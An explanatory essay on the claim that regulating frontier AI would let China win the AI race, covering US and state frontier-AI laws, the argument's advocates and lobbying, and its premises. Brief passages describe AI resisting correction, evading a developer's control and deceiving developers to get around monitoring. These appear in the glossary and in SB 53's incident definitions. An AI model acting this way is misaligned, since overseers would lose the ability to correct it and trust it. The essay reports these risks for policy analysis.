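# The argument that regulating frontier AI would let China win the AI race

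## Which rules for frontier AI models are in dispute?

The race argument is the claim that the United States should reject safety rules for its most capable AI models because they would let China take the lead in AI. Its advocates argue that such rules slow American developers but not their Chinese rivals, who are already close behind. They also argue that whoever leads in AI will be stronger economically and militarily.

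As of December 2026, "safety rules" covers a voluntary federal scheme, three state laws that require developers to publish and report information, and a proposal to let the government stop the release of a model. A release ban could plausibly delay a developer by months, but it is much harder to see how a reporting duty would.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run these models, and it depends mainly on advanced chips. Lawmakers use compute as a rough measure of capability because developers can estimate how much a model will need before training starts. The measure is rough because better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer calculations.

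An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify the model. The developer cannot take the parameters back, so a check on a dangerous model has to come before publication.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from humanity. Some researchers fear loss of control because training rewards a model for behavior that looks right, so developers cannot be sure what goals it has acquired. They worry that a system more capable than its overseers could pursue the wrong goals and resist correction.

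### Two earlier attempts

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share their safety test results. It did not give any agency the power to block a model's release. According to the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026), the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office and has since resisted most proposals it thought might impede AI innovation.

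California's legislature tried to impose much stricter rules in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and it would have let the state attorney general sue them over violations that did damage.

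Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 grew out of that report, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor." New York's legislature at first went further, passing a frontier AI bill in June 2025 that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

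### The voluntary federal framework

The lightest of the current arrangements binds nobody. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after postponing an earlier version. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure for models with strong hacking abilities:

- Security agencies build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models.
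- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, on the basis of those tests, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model."
- A developer that has chosen to take part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners."
- Government and developer together pick those partners, with the aim of strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

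The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14 days.

Only cyber capabilities count toward the designation. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that tended to escape its developer's control, would not qualify on that ground alone. The cyber part has gaps too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it.

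The administration said at the start of August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had still not published it as of September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Outsiders therefore could not check what participating companies had agreed to do.

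### The state disclosure laws

So far, the only binding US rules written for frontier developers are laws in three states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and groups them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

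The three sets of rules share most of their wording, so California's can represent all three. SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training. Companies below that threshold have no duties under the law, whatever their revenue. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer," one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

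A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides which capabilities would be dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects a model's parameters from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, it also publishes a report that summarizes its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. The model cards companies already issue can serve as this report. About every three months, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report with each new model. All frontier developers must report serious incidents.

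These rules all concern "catastrophic risk," which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or grave crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far below extinction, but the law does address loss of control, the fear behind extinction risk. California's findings mention it, and the incidents that developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased risk.

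SB 53 lets each developer set its own safety standard. The developer must publish a framework describing how it handles risk and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. No official decides whether the framework is strict enough or whether a developer may release a model. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so much of the law requires them to do what they were already doing.

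| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
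| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Overseeing body | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

New York's law was originally closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended act on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the provisions that the amendments removed. These provisions barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm," required a yearly audit, protected whistleblowers and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show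 Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of the audit requirement to months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

The final text from the New York State Senate (2026) still lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules, including further reporting requirements, which California's agency cannot do. The burden in New York could therefore grow without a new law.

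Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's transparency section, which includes following the company's own framework, but does not have to test the model. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company. The company must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

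More states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. But by March 2026, Cooley reports, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

### Power to block a release

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, supported all three state laws and in June 2026 proposed going well beyond them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that disclosure was the sensible first step in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and detailed rules would probably have missed them. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models posed serious risks to cybersecurity. Amodei expects biological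 risks to follow soon.

Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block or deter deployment only if the results showed unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and there would be safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favoritism. Amodei compares this system to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Developers would also have to protect their models' parameters from theft and report incidents promptly.

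Unlike SB 53, this rule would have someone outside the company judge the model, and a bad result could keep the model off the market. It is still one company's proposal.

A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in September by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft would replace state disclosure laws with a stronger federal power, so whether to override the states is a separate question from how strict the rules should be.

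### AI laws that are about something else

Most American AI laws don't specifically regulate frontier models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills and 150 enacted laws as of July 2026. The Institute for Family Studies counts 276 enacted bills because it includes measures such as state budgets that fund AI research. The three frontier laws make up 2% or less of enacted laws on either count.

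The remaining rules deal with particular uses and harms. Bias laws cover companies that use AI to make decisions about people, for example in hiring. Child-safety laws cover companion chatbots and AI-generated abuse images. Copyright is harder to classify. A ban on training with protected works would seriously affect frontier developers, but its purpose is to protect authors and publishers, and it would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

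Opponents of regulation often group all of these rules together. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, lists ten kinds of state AI law it finds objectionable, with the RAISE Act between Nevada's ban on AI mental healthcare and a California law on labeling the origin of AI content. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, did something similar in a June 2026 interview. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him warning that "an FDA for AI" could make the US lose the race, then calling for a single national rulebook to replace the patchwork of state laws. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug may be sold, but no state's frontier law gives an agency that power over AI models.

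## Who says regulation would hand China the lead?

The argument was at least eight years old when Sacks warned in 2026 that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose the race. Facebook executives made it first, against privacy and antitrust rules. Venture capitalists used it against AI safety rules in 2023 and 2024, and the Trump administration adopted it as its official position in 2025. Plenty of Democrats and people worried about extinction risk also talk about a race with China, but many of them want safety rules too.

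### Facebook's version

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch warned against overregulation, then asked which changes in the law would help. Zuckerberg suggested clearer explanations of how companies use data, complete control for users, and room for innovation. According to the US Senate record, he accepted "special consent" for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said American companies still had to be able to innovate there, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors."

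That was a mild version of the argument, since Zuckerberg accepted a rule and asked only that it leave companies some room. His notes for the hearing were blunter. Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* reproduces a line about a possible breakup of Facebook that was visible in a press photograph: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." Quartz also pointed out that China's face recognition companies owed much of their success to backing from a government that openly used the technology for surveillance. If so, looser consent rules in America would have done little to close the gap.

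Other companies and lobbyists soon made the same case. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collected examples:

- In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that Americans worried about the size of tech companies should remember that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones.
- In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper opposing several antitrust bills on national security grounds. Twelve former security officials signed a similar letter, and Politico found that every one of them had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to.
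- In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce invoked the "global race with China" against a federal privacy bill.

Sandberg's prediction looked weaker after Beijing took antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. The Biden administration rejected the reasoning, saying in its 2021 order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

### Andreessen's essay and the fight over SB 1047

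Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the argument to AI safety in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on the firm's website in June 2023. He opens by saying that AI will not destroy the world, but near the end he writes, "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). His reason is that China sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to spread that model around the world. He closes with the words "We win, they lose" and a call for Western dominance in AI (Fortune, 2023).

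Andreessen also thinks that extinction risk is imaginary. He argues that AI has no goals and is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill people. His conclusion depends heavily on this, because if safety rules prevent almost nothing, even a small chance that they help China is a good reason to reject them. But someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone could agree with him about China and still want the rules.

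A month later Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two different conversations about AI with the same official in Washington, according to Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*. He said that in the first, the government hated the technology companies and wanted to hurt them, but once he brought up China, the official wanted American companies to succeed.

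The following year his firm took this argument to the public by paying for the website stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The slogan's effect is hard to judge, and Governor Newsom gave a different reason for objecting to the bill. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry, says that the bill's opponents also widely used ordinary economic arguments, and that the China argument works best in Washington. There, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said that Republicans would not support any meaningful AI regulation, to preserve America's technological dominance.

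### The argument becomes official

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order, which doesn't mention China, made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and directed agencies to undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the Biden order, and R1 turned out to be surprisingly close to the best American models. Sacks said this showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

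R1 is weak evidence for that. DeepSeek built the model while the Biden order was in force, which shows that a Chinese company could become competitive during that time, but not that the order slowed any American company. The order mainly required frontier developers to submit reports, and Sacks gave no example of a model that the reporting had delayed.

R1 alarmed Democrats too. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment," according to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026). Schumer wanted the country to take the challenge seriously, but Sacks went further and wanted it to deregulate.

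Vice President JD Vance made the administration's case at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also suspected large companies of asking for safety regulation to keep out smaller competitors. He spent much of the speech criticizing European rules and alluded to China mainly as an authoritarian supplier of cheap technology that allies should not trust. His concerns about killing the industry and shutting out smaller companies would apply even if China had no AI industry.

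Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" on May 8, 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race argument, quotes him as saying "America has to beat China in the AI race." The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said "we want to win against China." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." Two years earlier, he had told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models.

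This agreement about China did not extend to deregulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Later that month, the administration published its fullest statement of the argument, the AI Action Plan. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) calls the plan's tagline, "Winning the Race," bold but uninspired. Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan's recommendations include removing regulatory barriers, building data centers faster, and discouraging state regulation by having federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding.

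The plan does support some safety work. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it supports research into how AI systems work and how to control them. The three signatories evidently thought the government could test models without losing to China. Kratsios, however, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

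In December 2025 Trump used the argument against state AI regulation. His order on a national AI framework says that the country is in a race with its adversaries, that to win, American companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation, and that excessive state regulation hinders this. The order gives other reasons, such as the difficulty of complying with 50 different sets of rules. It tells the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

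The administration has since presented winning as a form of safety. In spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In September, while rejecting calls for a slowdown, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

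### Two different races

People who agree that there is a race often disagree about what the winner gets.

Several of Biden's officials thought in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a competent human. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release in late 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The natural policy was to keep China from building AGI first by denying it advanced chips. Biden's officials also talked about misinformation, ethics and lost jobs, but Axios reporters quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) found them "unusually blunt in private" that what mattered was staying ahead of China.

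These officials believed in the race at least as firmly as Sacks did, and their administration introduced the reporting requirements he objected to. In his January 2025 farewell address, Biden both warned that AI could create new threats "unless safeguards are in place" and insisted that America, not China, must lead in developing it.

Some people known for taking AGI seriously went further than Biden. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar program to build computing and energy infrastructure. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

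Anthropic's Amodei agrees that there is a race but rejects the conclusion that Sacks draws from it. In 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share the benefits in exchange for liberalizing, or else face the coalition's stronger military. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. But he also supports the state disclosure laws and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

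Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, saw the race differently. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack," the chips, models and software that other countries build on. This is a competition for customers, so it favors selling more abroad, which helps explain why the administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling some chips to China in 2025. Phenomenal World reports that the decision angered many national security experts. The administration's official language has since moved away from the two men's view of AGI. Liu and Widder note that by September 2026 the White House was using the word "superintelligence" for its talks with Beijing.

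The case against safety rules looks strongest when someone combines the high stakes of a race to AGI with the lower danger of a race to sell ordinary products. If being a few months ahead in AGI could decide who rules the world, AGI is also powerful enough that losing control of it would be a catastrophe. If AI is closer to an ordinary product, there is less to fear from it, but a company delayed by a few months would lose some sales and may be able to win them back.

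### Money and lobbying

The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI had won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022.

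Andreessen Horowitz remains one of the most active promoters of the race argument. Semafor (2025) reported that Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, told a conference in April 2025 that "we must win" and that companies should focus on growth and not hold back innovation over possible harms. That August, the firm and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). The group raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

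Meta, the parent company of Facebook, makes this argument partly through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group. Responsible Statecraft reports that Meta had spent more than $85 million on the group by 2024, and that the group paid for advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation." In 2025 the group ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. Meta has also launched two super PACs, including one to shape AI policy in California. Zuckerberg accepted a consent rule in 2018, but Rendall and colleagues quote him writing by August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

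OpenAI made the argument directly to the White House in its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in them, with at least one in support of every proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. These requests have little to do with safety rules for frontier models. Altman had apparently made a similar argument as early as 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. He warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch."

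### When the Chips Are Down

The most direct study of this is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces the history of how technology companies and investors have talked about a race with China in places such as congressional hearings, advertisements and policy papers. It compares this with what the speakers were asking for, and with who funded or employed the people making policy. Liu's article in Transformer draws heavily on the study.

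They date American fears of losing the AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then, people have used the race to support very different policies. Zuckerberg used it to argue against regulation. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, joined Scale AI in arguing for more military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Biden's advisers cited the race to justify export controls. Under Trump, the chipmaker Nvidia has used it to argue against them, saying that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world."

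The researchers also find that a different network influenced each president's administration. Biden's officials listened to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and to two research organizations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both organizations received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Trump's top AI appointees came largely from the circle around Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel.

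This is good evidence of who used the argument and what they wanted, but weaker evidence that it changed what governments did. The Pentagon might have spent more on AI anyway, and companies usually gave several reasons at once. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, tells Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Andreessen had said much the same from the other side. Both are well placed to describe how Washington works, but neither could say what would have happened without the argument.

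The study is also connected to the foundation that supported RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Hashim edits Transformer, and the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder. The article discloses this.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Many of the people who make the race argument would profit if Washington believed it. According to Transformer, Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI. Vance worked for one of Thiel's venture capital firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and so did Altman personally.

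Those who favor safety rules or export controls also have financial interests. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centers. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains when export controls deprive them of chips.

A speaker's financial interest doesn't make the race argument wrong. If a rule would delay American models by six months and let a Chinese company overtake them, that would be just as true when an investor in American AI said it, and an investor might even be the first to notice. But the interest does affect how far to trust someone who offers no evidence. It is also suspicious when companies in the same industry say that China will win unless they get their way on privacy, then antitrust, then copyright, then safety, because this suggests that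 some of them started from the conclusion. Even if the earlier warnings were overblown, though, SB 1047 could have been a bad idea.

Not everyone who worries about China has money at stake. Schumer, Cantwell and Biden's officials all took the competition seriously without asking for less regulation because of it. Their agreement is some support for the claim that the competition matters, but not for the claim that safety rules would make the US lose it. The argument's best-known advocates have offered little support for that second claim. Neither Andreessen, in his essay, nor Sacks, in his statement about DeepSeek, estimated how many months any rule would set the US back.

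## What would have to be true for the argument to succeed?

David Sacks gave an unusually full version of the race argument in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. The model had come first in a public ranking for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks said it was also at or near the frontier on other tests. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and proposals for federal approval of new models, and warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules."

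Even this version leaves out two steps. Anyone who wants to reject a safety rule because of China also has to show that a Chinese lead would be bad, and that it would be worse than whatever the rule might prevent. The whole argument has five premises:

1. China is close behind the United States in AI.
2. China will not bind its own developers in a comparable way.
3. The rule would slow American developers enough to matter.
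4. A Chinese lead would be very bad.
5. The added risk of a Chinese lead outweighs the harm that the rule would prevent.

If all five conditions hold for a particular rule, the United States should reject the rule unless it can protect its lead another way, such as through tighter export controls.

The first three premises are empirical. The fourth is partly empirical, because it depends on what China would do with a lead, and partly a judgment about how bad that would be. The fifth combines estimates of probability with a value judgment about how much worse human extinction would be than a world dominated by an authoritarian state, and people who agree on all the facts about China could still disagree about that.

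### The empirical premises

For the argument to succeed, a rule would have to delay American developers by at least as long as their lead over China. A one-month delay would not erase a six-month lead. Sacks has put Chinese models three to six months behind, according to Wccftech. But Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot" (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). In the same speech he refused to "stifle" AI, but if he is right about the lead, the United States could accept some delay and still be ahead.

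The second premise is a prediction about a foreign government, and American policy could affect whether it comes true. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Bessent meant this as a reason to stay ahead. But if the talks led to similar rules in both countries, the rules would slow both sides and the race argument would be much weaker.

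On the third premise, advocates tend to treat very different obstacles as one. Sacks's complaint in July covered both data center bans, which limit compute, and approval requirements, which delay releases. Evidence that the bans would hurt American developers is little evidence that approval requirements would. In January he had gone further and called the "AI doomer" mindset a "self-inflicted injury," Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by maybe 1 to 2 percent.

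### Two meanings of winning

Governments and companies are racing without a clear idea of what winning would look like, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*. In the American debate, people mostly mean one of two things by "winning."

For Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American chips and models. MeriTalk reports that he would call it winning if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share," although Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) points out that market share is hard to calculate.

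For Leopold Aschenbrenner, winning means reaching superintelligence first and gaining a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out the reasoning behind this view. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the country with the best systems improves them fastest, so its advantage keeps growing. It uses them to develop new weapons and defenses, perhaps including cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating, until it can disarm its opponents with few losses of its own. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive," but only if AI improves very rapidly once it starts doing the research.

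The two meanings call for different evidence:

| | The world runs on American technology | The first to reach superintelligence dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of who is ahead | Sales, prices, users, share of the world's AI chips | The best models, including unreleased ones; compute; how much AI research AI can do |
| Effect of a rule that delays a release | Lost customers | Small, if the developer can keep using the model for research |
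| Effect of falling six months behind | Lost revenue, some of it recoverable | Possibly permanent defeat |
| Effect of selling chips to China | More American market share | More compute for the rival |

Nvidia alone has roughly 85 percent of the global market for the chips that train frontier models, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). So in Sacks's sense, the United States is winning comfortably in chips. But a Chinese company with a small share of the world's chips might reach superintelligence first if it could gather enough of them for its own research.

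Kimi K3 is also mainly evidence about the market. Customers have good reasons to switch to it, since it cost roughly 40 percent less than the American models it beat and Moonshot planned to make it open-weight. Its high score in website coding is much weaker evidence about whether Chinese systems will soon be able to do AI research by themselves.

### How speakers move between the two

Trump's UN speech shows how easily the meanings get confused. He said that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins," and announced that American government documents would now use "super intelligence" as the name for AI in general, which includes the chatbots and coding tools that companies already sell. He accepted the rewards that people associate with superintelligence but not the danger. He mocked people who say that AI will "kill us all," comparing them to those who warned about global warming, according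 to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

Sacks has had a similar difficulty. In August 2025 he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) explains that he thought fears of one model dominating the rest looked far-fetched because several strong models were competing. If so, a Chinese model at the top of a ranking will not dominate the others either, and Kimi K3 is a commercial problem for American companies. Sacks did add that the situation could change.

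Moving between the two meanings isn't always a mistake, because sales help pay for research and better models attract more customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes the second point. It also calls "race" a misleading word because it suggests a finish line. The paper instead describes four areas of competition, of which it considers the first the most important: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability as AI changes its economy. Still, anyone who argues that lost sales would end in military defeat has to explain how one would lead to the other.

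### What would a Chinese lead bring?

Officials usually answer this briefly. Bessent said in June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," ranking it above safety and job losses. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that losing America's edge "would be a national security threat," according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Johnson also wanted "some guardrails," so he evidently didn't think the threat ruled out all regulation.

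Anthropic's paper is more specific. Its main fears are:

- **Repression.** Dictatorships have always needed people to do their surveillance and policing. Powerful AI could do much of that work, and China could sell the systems to other authoritarian governments.
- **Military power.** China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects a new capability to reach the field within weeks.
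- **Hacking.** If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

Amodei added a fourth fear in a September essay. He wrote that American companies were carefully avoiding risks that Chinese projects would take with alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Even if nothing went wrong, he argued, China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-driven drones.

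Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes this passage and replies that Amodei asserts the danger without demonstrating it. Bauschard agrees that the United States needs AI for its defense and cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained units to field drones, and it may be ahead in some of these and behind in others. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter.

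By that standard, some of Anthropic's fears are stronger than others. Repression inside China hardly requires a lead. The government already uses AI to censor speech and track dissidents, and a model six months behind the best American one would probably work nearly as well for both. A lead would matter more for exports, although low prices might matter just as much.

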